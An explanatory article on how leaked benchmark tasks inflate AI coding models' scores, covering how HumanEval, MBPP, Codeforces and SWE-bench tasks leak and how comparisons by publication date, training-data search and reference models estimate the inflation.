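# Measuring how much leaked benchmark tasks inflate the scores of AI coding models

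## What a comparison of leaked and clean coding tasks measures

AI coding models are language models that write and repair programs. Developers measure and report their ability using benchmarks, which are public sets of programming tasks. They also train the models on large amounts of text and code from the internet, where the benchmarks are published, so a model may be tested on tasks that appeared in its training data along with their solutions. Researchers call this contamination or leakage. It makes scores ambiguous, because a model that scores 80 per cent may be able to solve four out of five problems of a certain kind, or it may be able to solve fewer and have memorized solutions to the rest.

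To separate the two, researchers compare a model's score on a *leaked set*, tasks whose statement or solution it probably saw in training, with its score on a *clean set*, tasks it probably did not see. Papers also call the first set "contaminated" and the second "decontaminated" or "held-out". Interpreting the difference between the scores takes some knowledge of how the benchmarks work, what leaks, and which number a study reports.

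### How coding benchmarks work

Each task in a coding benchmark has a description for the model and a set of tests for the grader. The model writes code, the grader runs the tests, and the task counts as solved only if all of them pass. The share of tasks that a model solves on one attempt is its *pass rate*, also called pass@1 or, for repair tasks, the resolution rate. Any correct program passes, even if it differs from the benchmark author's. A correct program that the model recalls from memory also passes, so the pass rate alone cannot show whether the model remembered its program or worked it out.

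HumanEval and MBPP consist of short functions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It has 164 problems, each with a function's name, a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied their training data, already held solutions to problems from many other sources. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced MBPP in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Crowd workers wrote its 974 basic Python problems, 500 of which form the test set. The reference solutions average under seven lines. Each MBPP prompt includes the problem's three tests, so the model can see what the grader will check.

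Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests, with problems that require correct and fast algorithms. The site keeps its tests hidden, so Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, submitted the models' programs to the site for judging. The site rates each problem's difficulty from human results, so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving the problem the first time they see it.

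SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's everyday work. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A year later, software developers working for OpenAI screened a large sample of them to select the 500 tasks in the Verified set (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit that code. Some of the hidden tests fail before a correct fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and catch edits that break something else. The fix that the project's own programmers wrote is called the *gold patch*.

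### How tasks leak

The crudest leak is a copy of the benchmark in the training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers from Xinxu AI and GAIR gave four publicly released base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved HumanEval problems and one new one, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce the test set in order, with problems and reference solutions that were not in its input, including the original's misspelling "examble". It recited 96.3 per cent of HumanEval this way, while the lowest figure among the four models was 6.7 per cent. Copies can enter the training data by accident, when a developer scrapes the benchmark's own files along with other material, or through question-and-answer data for later training stages. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026)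 also lists a deliberate route, in which developers include test items to raise a score.

Altered copies are harder to find than exact ones. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched a public collection of training code called the Stack for MBPP's solutions. They found one with its function renamed and most of its lines turned into comments. Another solution, which checks whether all the numbers in a list differ, appeared as a function about graphs with the same structure but different names. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a looser match in training code that flattens a nested list, as one MBPP task requires, but uses a different method from the reference solution. Training items that pose or solve the same problem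 in other words or other code are called *semantic duplicates*, and filters that look for matching strings mostly miss them.

SWE-bench solutions can enter training data even if nobody copies the benchmark. Every task comes from a fix that the project has since adopted, so any later copy of the project's code contains the solution. When OpenAI released the Verified set, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. A project's documentation can also reveal details of a solution. One task from the web framework Django has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 reproduced a detail from Django's release notes in its written reasoning, namely that the parameter arrived around version 4.1.

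Answers can also leak through what programmers write to each other. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) documents models answering questions about software projects with near-verbatim copies of accepted answers from the forum Stack Overflow. Codeforces hides its tests, but its contest blog posts contain official solutions, which *When Elo Lies* (2026) collected without trouble. Hidden tests can leak too. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the instructions it had received for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. It listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task states none of them.

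### What a model may remember

After these leaks, a model may recall a task verbatim or only in part. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a Django task, the model wrote out details of the issue and the gold patch, a small change to the pattern that valid usernames must match. Partial recall covers fragments such as a file path, a function name or a parameter. Remembering a path saves some searching, but remembering a parameter name can determine whether the model passes if the tests look for exactly that name.

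Familiarity with a repository is a still weaker form of exposure. A model trained repeatedly on Django's code can find the authentication code and follow the project's naming conventions, even if it never saw the fix. Whether this advantage should count against the score depends on what the score is used to show. An experienced Django maintainer has the same advantage, and it isn't cheating, but a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a company's private code. A solved task is evidence that the model can solve a fully unseen problem only if the model had seen neither the fix nor the surrounding code.

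Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to grade recall on SWE-bench Verified. Human experts showed a model an issue description piece by piece, without the code, and judged whether its replies contained task-specific content that the experts had not yet revealed. They graded the replies as no valid recall, recall of a file or symbol, recall of the logic of the repair, or recall of the patch or the tests. For every model they examined, more than 65 per cent of the tasks showed some evidence of a leak, and more than 18 per cent showed recall of the patch or the tests. The second figure is firmer evidence of a leak, because a capable model can often guess which file is at fault from half of a bug report, while exact lines of a patch are much harder to guess.

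*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) places a third regime, comprehension, between memorisation and reasoning. In this regime, a model relies on learned associations that survive rewording but does no step-by-step search. For example, a model may have seen either 3 or 10,000 school mathematics problems of one type. The fourth problem may still demand real work, while the 10,001st may need only a familiar pattern. No particular number in between marks the point where solving ends and remembering begins. The nested-list task above also falls between the two, because a model that has met dozens of list-flattening functions can write another without reciting one or discovering anything new.

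Exposure also does not guarantee success. Riddell and colleagues describe MBPP tasks that the model StarCoderBase failed even though their solutions occurred ten or more times in its training data. One task is to find the closest number smaller than n. The solution is to return n − 1, a line so common in code that the model may never have connected it with that description. Outside coding, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52 per cent of the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions overlapped with Llama 3's training data, with virtually no effect on performance. Counting leaked tasks is therefore not enough to determine how much the leak changed the score.

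### From a gap to an inflation figure

*Inflation* is the reported score minus the score that the same model would have had if its developers had trained it without the leak. Nobody observes the second score for a large commercial model, because that would mean training the model again, but researchers can produce it on a small scale. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on data that included test items, repeated one, three or five times, and another copy on the same number of examples with no test items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) calls such work causal analysis and contrasts it with post-hoc analysis, which takes a finished model and splits the benchmark into leaked and clean parts. Post-hoc analysis takes far less computation, but it yields only a correlation, so estimating inflation from it requires assumptions.

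Let f be the share of the benchmark's tasks that leaked, and let p_leaked and p_clean be the model's pass rates on the two parts. The overall score is their weighted average:

observed score = f × p_leaked + (1 − f) × p_clean

Now imagine the same model trained without the leak, with pass rates q_leaked and q_clean on the same two groups of tasks. Its score would be f × q_leaked + (1 − f) × q_clean, and inflation is the difference between the two lines. Suppose first that the leak did nothing for the clean tasks, so that q_clean equals p_clean. The clean terms cancel, and what remains is f × (p_leaked − q_leaked). The unknown here is q_leaked, how well the model would have done on the leaked tasks had they not leaked. If the two groups are equally hard, it would have done as well on them as on the clean ones, and p_clean can stand in for q_leaked:

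inflation = f × (p_leaked − p_clean)

Subtracting p_clean from the observed score gives the same number, which Singh and colleagues call the estimated performance gain. The term in brackets, p_leaked − p_clean, is the *gap*.

Both assumptions can fail. If the leaked tasks were easier to begin with, the formula overstates inflation by f × (q_leaked − q_clean). If the leak also helped with the clean tasks, the formula understates inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half. *Matched sets* are two sets of tasks that are alike in everything that affects the score except exposure in training. Most of the effort in this field goes into obtaining them.

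In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, 200 have leaked. A model solves 160 of the leaked tasks and 150 of the 300 clean ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 310 / 500 | 62% |
| Gap | 80 − 50 | 30 points |
| Inflation, if the sets are equally hard | 0.4 × 30 | 12 points |
| Relative drop from observed score to clean score | 12 / 62 | 19% |
| Relative drop from leaked score to clean score | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |

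Papers can therefore report one model's results on one benchmark as 12, 19, 30 or 37.5, and a reader who takes the 19 or the 37.5 for percentage points will overestimate the problem. If the leaked tasks were somewhat easier, and the model would have solved 60 per cent of them without any leak, the table's raw counts would be the same, but true inflation would be 0.4 × (80 − 60), or 8 points. The other 4 of the 12 points would come from the difference in difficulty.

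Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches in StarCoderBase-15.5B's training data for the solutions to 104 of MBPP's 500 test tasks. The model solved 71.2 per cent of those tasks and 33.8 per cent of the rest, or 41.6 per cent overall. The paper reports the fall from 41.6 to 33.8 as −18.8%, which is a relative drop rather than a difference in points. The gap between leaked and clean tasks is 37.4 points, and the leak inflated the overall score by 7.8 points if the 104 tasks were no easier than the others. For a second model, Pythia-12B, only 18 of the 500 solutions had perfect matches in the training data. Its results imply a gap of about 22 points, but removing the 18 tasks lowers its score by just 0.8 points, from 17.8 to 17.0 per cent, because they make up so little of the test.

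*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher correction, the "Anti-Hack" score, which gives leaked tasks no credit but still counts them in the total. In the invented example, it would cut the score from 62 per cent to 30, a loss of 32 points where the inflation is 12. This correction amounts to assuming that the model could not have solved any leaked task by itself, so the loss is better read as an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed. The correction and the gap between leaked and clean tasks can give very different results. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved all of HumanEval, but without credit for leaked problems its score falls from 100 to 3.66 per cent. The remaining points come from the six problems it did not recite. It solved those too, so the gap between leaked and clean tasks is zero. Neither 96 points nor zero is a believable estimate of the inflation, because a model that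 solves everything cannot show a gap, and six short functions are a poor clean set in any case.

Pass rates on leaked and clean tasks can also differ for reasons other than memorization, so the comparison needs controls. The most obvious reason is difficulty. Simple problems get posted and copied more often, so the leaked set may be easier from the start; Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. The topics may also differ. Jimenez and colleagues found that success rates varied across the 12 SWE-bench projects in a similar pattern for every model, so a leaked set that leans towards one project will have a different pass rate for that reason alone. Newer tasks may depend on library versions that the model never learned about, and it may fail them for that reason rather than because it hasn't seen the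 answers. One set may also have more faulty tests that reject correct programs. Finally, chance can produce a large gap when the sets are small. With only 18 leaked tasks, as for Pythia-12B, the margin of error on the leaked pass rate is roughly 22 points either way, about the size of the gap.

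## Comparing tasks published before and after a model's training cutoff

The simplest way to get a leaked set and a clean set of tasks is to sort them by date, because a model cannot have trained on a task that did not exist yet. Tasks published before the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which nothing entered its training data, go into the leaked set, and later tasks go into the clean set. This works even for commercial models whose developers keep their training data secret. However, an early date shows only that a task could have leaked, and the two sets differ in age as well as in whether the model could have seen them.

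### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that, on the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up such informal tests with a study of thousands of problems from Codeforces (2010 to 2023) and Project Euler (2001 to 2023), a website of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. The study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a training cutoff of September 2021. On Codeforces the models wrote programs, and each problem's score was the share of test cases the program passed, so a faulty program could earn partial credit. On Project Euler the models had to state the answer directly.

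To estimate how often a problem might have occurred in the training data, Roberts and colleagues counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories that mention the website. They called this count GitHub presence. They then fitted a regression that, written out, has this form:

log-odds of passing a test case = b₀ + b₁ × difficulty + b₂ × log(GitHub presence)

The coefficients could differ between problems published before the cutoff and those published after it. Popular problems may be easier or better explained than obscure ones, in which case models would do better on them even without a leak. That advantage should persist after the cutoff, so if the association between presence and success stops there, the training data are the more likely explanation.

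The results are odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of passing change when a variable rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no association.

| Odds ratio | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5-Turbo, before | GPT-3.5-Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub presence, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Difficulty, Codeforces | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.115 | 0.228 |
| GitHub presence, Project Euler | 1.478 | no estimate | 1.277 | no estimate |

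For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the association with GitHub mentions disappears for problems published after the cutoff. The 95 per cent interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.986 to 1.014, which excludes the 1.045 found for earlier problems. The interval is probably too narrow, since the regression treats test cases as independent although one program's test cases tend to pass or fail together. The effect before the cutoff is small. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1 GitHub mention to 100 raises the odds of passing by about 22 per cent, which would lift a 50 per cent chance to 55 per cent. The leak as a whole may have been worth more than those five points, because a model may have learned a problem from Codeforces itself, which a count of GitHub mentions would miss.

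On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 72 later problems in the regression. The paper lists odds ratios of 1.000 for them, but the intervals are infinite, so the ratios can't show whether a problem's presence on GitHub affected the odds of solving it. The lack of any solutions is more informative, because GPT-4 did solve some of the older problems. This suggests it had seen their answers before, since it is hard to produce the result of a long computation without running it.

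The models were less likely to solve harder problems both before and after the cutoff, but difficulty had a smaller effect after it. One explanation is that leaks had helped most with the easy problems, which would fit He's result of ten out of ten. Roberts and colleagues did not settle on a cause and could not rule out that the problems had changed in some other way over the years. They also asked the models to recall a problem's title from its number. A problem's presence on GitHub made no difference to how well the models recalled its title, before or after the cutoff.

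### Contest problems month by month

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) created *LiveCodeBench*, a standing benchmark for comparing scores by date. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all on the websites LeetCode (235) and AtCoder (267), and recorded the date of each contest so that anyone testing a new model can restrict the score to problems from after its cutoff. They tested 52 models and plotted scores by month.

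DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding models, released in September 2023, showed the steepest fall, with much lower scores on LeetCode problems from contests after August. The base model solved about 60 per cent of the problems from May and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's score fell for LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5 per cent of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3 per cent of the later ones.

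DeepSeek's 60-point drop is a poor estimate of the leak's effect, because it compares a very good month with a very bad one, and each month had only about 18 LeetCode problems. Across all three websites, the same base model solved about 16 per cent of the problems published from September onwards, so its near-zero LeetCode score in September was probably partly bad luck.

Several models, including GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models, showed no drastic change from month to month. GPT-4-Turbo is the most useful of these because its cutoff was April 2023, a month before the oldest problem in the benchmark, so every problem was new to it. It can serve as a *reference model*, a model trained on neither set, whose scores show whether the two sets are equally hard. If LeetCode's problems had become much harder in the autumn of 2023, GPT-4-Turbo should have done worse on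 them too.

Scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems. On AtCoder, they stayed fairly level for all models, except possibly in May and June 2023. The most likely reason is that the training data contained many LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder, even though the older problems on both sites were equally old. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed higher scores on the LeetCode contests of July and August and acknowledged that those problems might have leaked.

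### Fresh tasks from software repositories

Repository tasks are harder to collect continuously, because each one needs a working installation of the project as it stood before the fix. Two papers from 2025 automate this. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) starts from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub and uses a language model to write the installation instructions. It checks each task's tests before and after the fix, as SWE-bench does, and keeps 21,336 Python tasks, 294 of which form the benchmark. It runs every model five times with the same simple agent (the program through which a model reads files and issues commands) and flags results on tasks that predate the model's release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to build SWE-bench-Live, which has 1,319 tasks from issues dated January 2024 to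 April 2025.

Within SWE-rebench, the dates revealed little. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in mid-April, did noticeably worse on the newer ones, falling from 31.1 to 26.7 per cent. The differences were much larger when they compared the March–April tasks with SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Difference |
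|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 points |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues found an even larger difference. The agent OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with identical settings, solved 43.20 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25 per cent of SWE-bench-Live.

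Both papers suggest that leaks or overfitting explain part of these differences, but the task sets are poorly matched. Software developers screened the Verified tasks by hand, while the newer sets rely on automatic checks. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unsolvable from the issue text alone, which lowers scores for every model. Scores also depend on the size of the fix. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48 per cent of the tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10 per cent of those whose gold patch touched three or more files. A modest change in the mix of small and large fixes could therefore produce much of the 24-point difference.

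Zhang and colleagues also found that Claude solved 22.96 per cent of the 216 Live tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, against 18.89 per cent of the rest. Familiar repositories therefore account for at most about 4 points of the 24-point gap between its Verified and Live scores. Its success rate was roughly level for issues from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer issues are no harder, but that follows only if the older ones had not leaked. The level rate suggests that ordinary exposure to a year-old fix on GitHub helped Claude little. If leaks explain most of the gap, they probably came from the extra copies and discussion that a famous benchmark attracts.

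The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) includes results on 57 tasks from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3 per cent, GPT-5.2 followed with 64.4, and the top ten entries were within about five points of each other. TheWinCentral reports that a later update puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues used the March 2026 tasks as a clean control for an experiment with rewritten code.

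Scores on SWE-bench Verified have nearly reached the maximum. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived the benchmark, and its results show Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solving at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every difficulty band. These models are newer than the ones in the February run, so subtracting that run's 65 per cent from their scores would not measure the effect of leaked tasks.

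### Drift, uncertain cutoffs and ageing

Tasks change over the years even if nobody intends it. On Codeforces, Roberts and colleagues found that after the September 2021 cutoff, the median length of a test input rose from 18 to 38 characters in the public test cases and from 21 to 27 in the private ones. The models also did better on the private test cases than on the public ones after the cutoff, although the public ones are normally simple examples. Comparing only tasks with the same difficulty label removes some of this drift, provided that a label such as "medium" keeps its meaning over time.

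Changes in how a benchmark is run can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7 per cent of SWE-rebench's January 2026 tasks, as AI-Radar reported, and 65.3 per cent of February's. Kimi K2.5 went from 37.9 to 58.5 per cent. Between the two runs, the maintainers had removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked examples from the prompt, and begun to describe functions that the tests call by name. Anyone comparing the two months without knowing this would conclude that the models do far better on newer tasks. The two sets also had only 48 and 57 tasks, so chance could account for part of the rise.

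Cutoffs are often vague or undisclosed. If a developer does not publish one, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, and SWE-rebench's flags always use release dates. This keeps leaked tasks out of the clean set, but it also puts tasks the model never saw into the leaked set, which shrinks the measured gap. If the true gap is 20 points and a quarter of the tasks from before the release came after the cutoff, the measured gap is 15. Tasks published shortly before the cutoff also shrink the gap, because few people had time to copy or discuss them by then.

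Later training stages cause some leaked tasks to be counted as clean. Developers usually stop collecting the main training data at the stated cutoff, but then train the model further on newer material, such as conversations and human ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a small amount from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest the same explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose odds ratio for GitHub presence stayed slightly above 1 on later problems (1.014, p = 0.08). If some supposedly clean tasks have leaked, the measured gap is again too small. A new task may also be a reworded old one, which cannot be detected from its date.

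Even a clean test set can become contaminated after its release. Andriushchenko (2026), in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks with ready-made environments, which makes it easy both to check the results and to train on the tasks. The 294 tasks of the original benchmark belong to a larger public dataset that Badertdinov and colleagues released for training. Researchers also keep using old versions of benchmarks. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, tests on a recent window of LiveCodeBench problems, but the newest problems in the version it uses date from April 2025, 17 months before the paper appeared in September 2026.

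### Using an older model as the control

If a model scores lower on tasks published after its training cutoff, the drop reflects both its lack of exposure to those tasks and any change in the tasks themselves. Comparing it with a model that has an earlier cutoff can separate these effects. Tasks published between the two cutoffs are leaked only for the newer model, and tasks published after both cutoffs are clean for both models. If the later tasks are harder, both models should do worse on them. If the newer model's score falls more than the older one's, the extra drop may come from the leak.

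A regression can express this for any number of models and tasks:

logit P(pass) = model ability − task difficulty + c × exposed

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The variable "exposed" is 1 if the task predates the model's cutoff and 0 otherwise. Without the last term, this is the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The coefficient c is how much exposure raises the log-odds for the same model on the same task, so exposure multiplies the odds by e^c. Because "exposed" depends only on dates, c is an average over tasks that the model memorized and tasks that never reached its training data. Roberts and colleagues' regression has no separate terms for models and tasks, so one model cannot serve as a control for another.

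In an invented example, an older model's training cutoff is the end of 2023 and a newer model's is the end of 2024. All tasks from the same year are equally difficult.

| | Tasks from 2024 | Tasks from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% (clean) | 30% (clean) |
| Newer model | 70% (leaked) | 50% (clean) |

The newer model passes 70 per cent of the 2024 tasks and 50 per cent of the 2025 tasks, a gap of 20 points. The older model, which saw neither year's tasks, drops from 40 to 30 per cent, so the 2025 tasks must be harder. The newer model's odds of passing are 3.5 times the older model's on the 2024 tasks (70/30 divided by 40/60) and 2.33 times on the 2025 tasks (50/50 divided by 30/70). Dividing 3.5 by 2.33 gives e^c = 1.5, so c is about 0.41. Without the leak, the newer model's odds on the 2024 tasks would have been 1.56 instead of 2.33, a pass rate of about 61 per cent. The leak therefore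 added about 9 points to its score on those tasks, less than half of the gap.

This calculation assumes that, without a leak, the newer model's advantage in log-odds would have been the same in both years. The assumption fails if newer models improve more on old tasks for other reasons. Two models tested on tasks from two years give only four pass rates, which are just enough to determine the unknowns, so the data can't test this assumption. Adding a third model that also predates both years allows a partial check, because the difference in log-odds between the two older models should be the same in both years.

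There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Developers may train new models on exercises that resemble an established benchmark without including any of its tasks. Jain and colleagues found a DeepSeek model only 4.3 points behind GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench. They suggest that open models may have had less varied fine-tuning data. The regression would include such an advantage in c. Unsolvable tasks can also create a false effect. Suppose two models would score 40 and 70 per cent on solvable tasks from either year, but a fifth of the 2025 tasks are impossible. Their 2025 scores fall to 32 and 56 per cent, and the formula gives e^c = 1.29 although nothing leaked. The estimate can also be too low, because a newer model has been trained on more recent versions of software libraries, which helps it most on new tasks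 and hides part of a leak's effect.

SWE-rebench tests two versions of DeepSeek-V3 that can be compared to check for a leak. The December 2024 version was released before the tasks from either period were published, while the March 2025 version could have been trained on those from January. The newer version scored 2.6 points higher on the January tasks (21.7 against 19.1 per cent) and 0.6 points lower on the March–April tasks (21.3 against 21.9). The *difference in differences*, the change in one model's score minus the change in the other's, is 3.2 points, but variation between repeated runs alone gives it a standard error of about 2.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with a small leak or none.

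On SWE-bench Verified, the March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version, but it had no lead on fresh tasks. Both versions were released after the benchmark was published, so the regression classifies both as exposed and predicts about the same difference between them on Verified as on fresh tasks. DeepSeek may have trained the March version on more copies of the Verified tasks or on similar repair exercises, and publication dates cannot show which explanation is correct.

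## Dividing one benchmark by what was in the training data

A task's publication date shows only that a model could have seen it. If the training data are public, researchers can search them for each task's solution and divide a single benchmark into leaked tasks, whose solutions appear in the data, and clean tasks, whose solutions do not. Both groups have the same authors, format and style of tests, which removes much of the drift that affects comparisons by date. The two groups may still differ in difficulty.

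### Searching open training data for solutions

In 2024, Riddell and colleagues divided the problems in HumanEval and MBPP by what was in the models' training data. The models are now outdated, but anyone can download the data they were trained on. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile, a large text collection that includes code from GitHub, and the StarCoderBase models on StarCoderData, a filtered part of the Stack.

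For each task, a program compared the solution with every stretch of text of the same length in the training files. It scored each stretch by how few single-character edits would turn it into the solution, and kept the 500 closest. Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, then scored how closely the structure of those 500 matched the solution's. Dolos ignores variable names and indentation, so it finds copies that the edit count misses. A task's similarity is the higher of its two scores, and the task counts as leaked if its similarity is 100, the maximum.

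| Solutions found | HumanEval (164 tasks) | MBPP (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| In the Pile | 20 (12.2%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| In StarCoderData | 31 (18.9%) | 104 (20.8%) |
| In both | 16 | 2 |

StarCoder's developers had tried to prevent this by deleting files that contained descriptions or solutions from the two benchmarks, including 558 Python files (*StarCoder*, 2023). But they found these files by matching strings, so altered copies stayed in.

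On HumanEval, StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 64.5 per cent of the leaked tasks and 22.6 per cent of the rest. This 42-point gap is slightly larger than the model's 37-point gap on MBPP. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 60.0 per cent of the HumanEval tasks found in the Pile and 8.3 per cent of the others.

These figures depend on the similarity above which a task counts as leaked. With a threshold of 90, StarCoderBase's score on the clean HumanEval tasks drops from 22.6 to 15.2 per cent. With a threshold of 80, the score goes back up to 20.0 per cent, but 63 per cent of the benchmark has been removed from the clean set. Even a similarity of 100 does not guarantee that the match is a copy of the solution. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, but the code that matches it at 100 counts the values that are zero or below. Some tasks labelled clean probably leaked, because the search covered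 only one solution per task and, in StarCoderData, only Python files.

### Checking whether the leaked tasks were easier

Because Riddell and colleagues had two collections of training data, they could use a reference model to check whether the leaked tasks were easier than the rest. CodeGen-NL had seen only 2 of the 104 MBPP solutions found in StarCoderData. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 11.5 per cent of those 104 tasks and 21.7 per cent of the other 396, so the leaked tasks were harder for a model that had seen almost none of their solutions.

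StarCoderBase's MBPP score may therefore be inflated by more than the 7.8 points estimated by assuming the two groups are equally hard. CodeGen-NL's odds of solving one of the 104 tasks were 0.47 times its odds on the rest. If difficulty affects StarCoderBase's odds in the same proportion, it would have solved about 19 per cent of the 104 tasks without the leak, instead of 71 per cent. The inflation would then be about 11 points. This estimate is rough because CodeGen-NL solved only 12 of the 104 tasks.

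The result on HumanEval is different. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 48.4 per cent of the 31 tasks found in StarCoderData and 6.8 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the leaked tasks were much easier. Riddell and colleagues point out that 16 of the 31 were also in the Pile, which CodeGen-NL was trained on, but this overlap does not explain the whole gap. The model solved 15 of the 31 tasks found in StarCoderData and 12 of the 20 found in the Pile, so it must have solved between 8 and 12 of the 16 shared tasks. That leaves 3 to 7 successes among the 15 tasks found only in StarCoderData, or 20 to 47 per cent. Among the 129 tasks found in neither collection, it solved 5 to 9, or 4 to 7 per cent.

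CodeGen-NL did better on HumanEval tasks that had leaked into StarCoderBase's training data, even when those tasks were not in its own training data. There are only 15 such tasks, so the evidence is thin, but StarCoderBase's 42-point gap on HumanEval probably overstates the effect of the leak. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between exposure and success does not depend on task difficulty. Their data support this for MBPP but not for HumanEval.

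### Why repair tasks need a different search

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 83 software engineering benchmarks, checking them against StarCoder's training data. An automatic filter compared 1.7 trillion pairs of benchmark and training items and kept those that shared at least 70 per cent of their word pairs. Eight programmers then reviewed the 6,643 candidates, with two people judging each one. On average, 4.8 per cent of the tasks in Python benchmarks had leaked, compared with 2.8 per cent in Java and 0.7 per cent in C and C++. The rate was 100 per cent for QuixBugs, a small set of classic bugs, and 10.6 per cent for SWE-bench Verified.

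Zhou and colleagues also found that StarCoder-7B's pass rate on APPS, a large set of programming problems, was 4.9 times as high on leaked tasks as on clean ones. This ratio doesn't show how many percentage points separated the two rates, since 4.9 and 1 per cent would produce it, and so would 49 and 10 per cent.

The 10.6 per cent for SWE-bench Verified is probably far too low. A typical gold patch changes a few lines in a long file. A copy of the whole file in the training data contains the fix, but it shares few word pairs with a task made up of a bug report and a short patch. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the fixes inside the files of the Stack v2, a newer and larger version of the Stack, and found 78.9 per cent of them.

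### Inferring exposure from a project's history

Wu and colleagues built BenchChecker to divide repair benchmarks even for commercial models, whose training data are secret. They assume that model developers train on recent copies of software projects, so a model probably saw a fix if the project was in its training data and the fix was still in the code just before the training cutoff. BenchChecker tests these two conditions separately.

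The repository test looks for signs that the model has memorized parts of the project. It selects code that recurs within the project and contains a word that is rare elsewhere, such as the function name `enableTypeCheck`. It gives the model the code before that word and counts a hit if the exact word appears in any of the model's replies. A small language model helps filter out words that are easy to guess from the context.

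A model will guess a few words correctly in projects it has never seen. Let P₀ be the chance of a hit in such a project, n the number of queries and k the number of hits. The probability of getting at least k hits by guessing is:

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i)

With 20 queries and P₀ = 0.1, four hits give p = 0.13 and five give p = 0.043, so it takes at least five to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. BenchChecker also gives more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words. The formula assumes that the queries are independent, but code from one project tends to repeat the same structures. Wu and colleagues therefore remove near-identical queries, though the assumption still holds only approximately.

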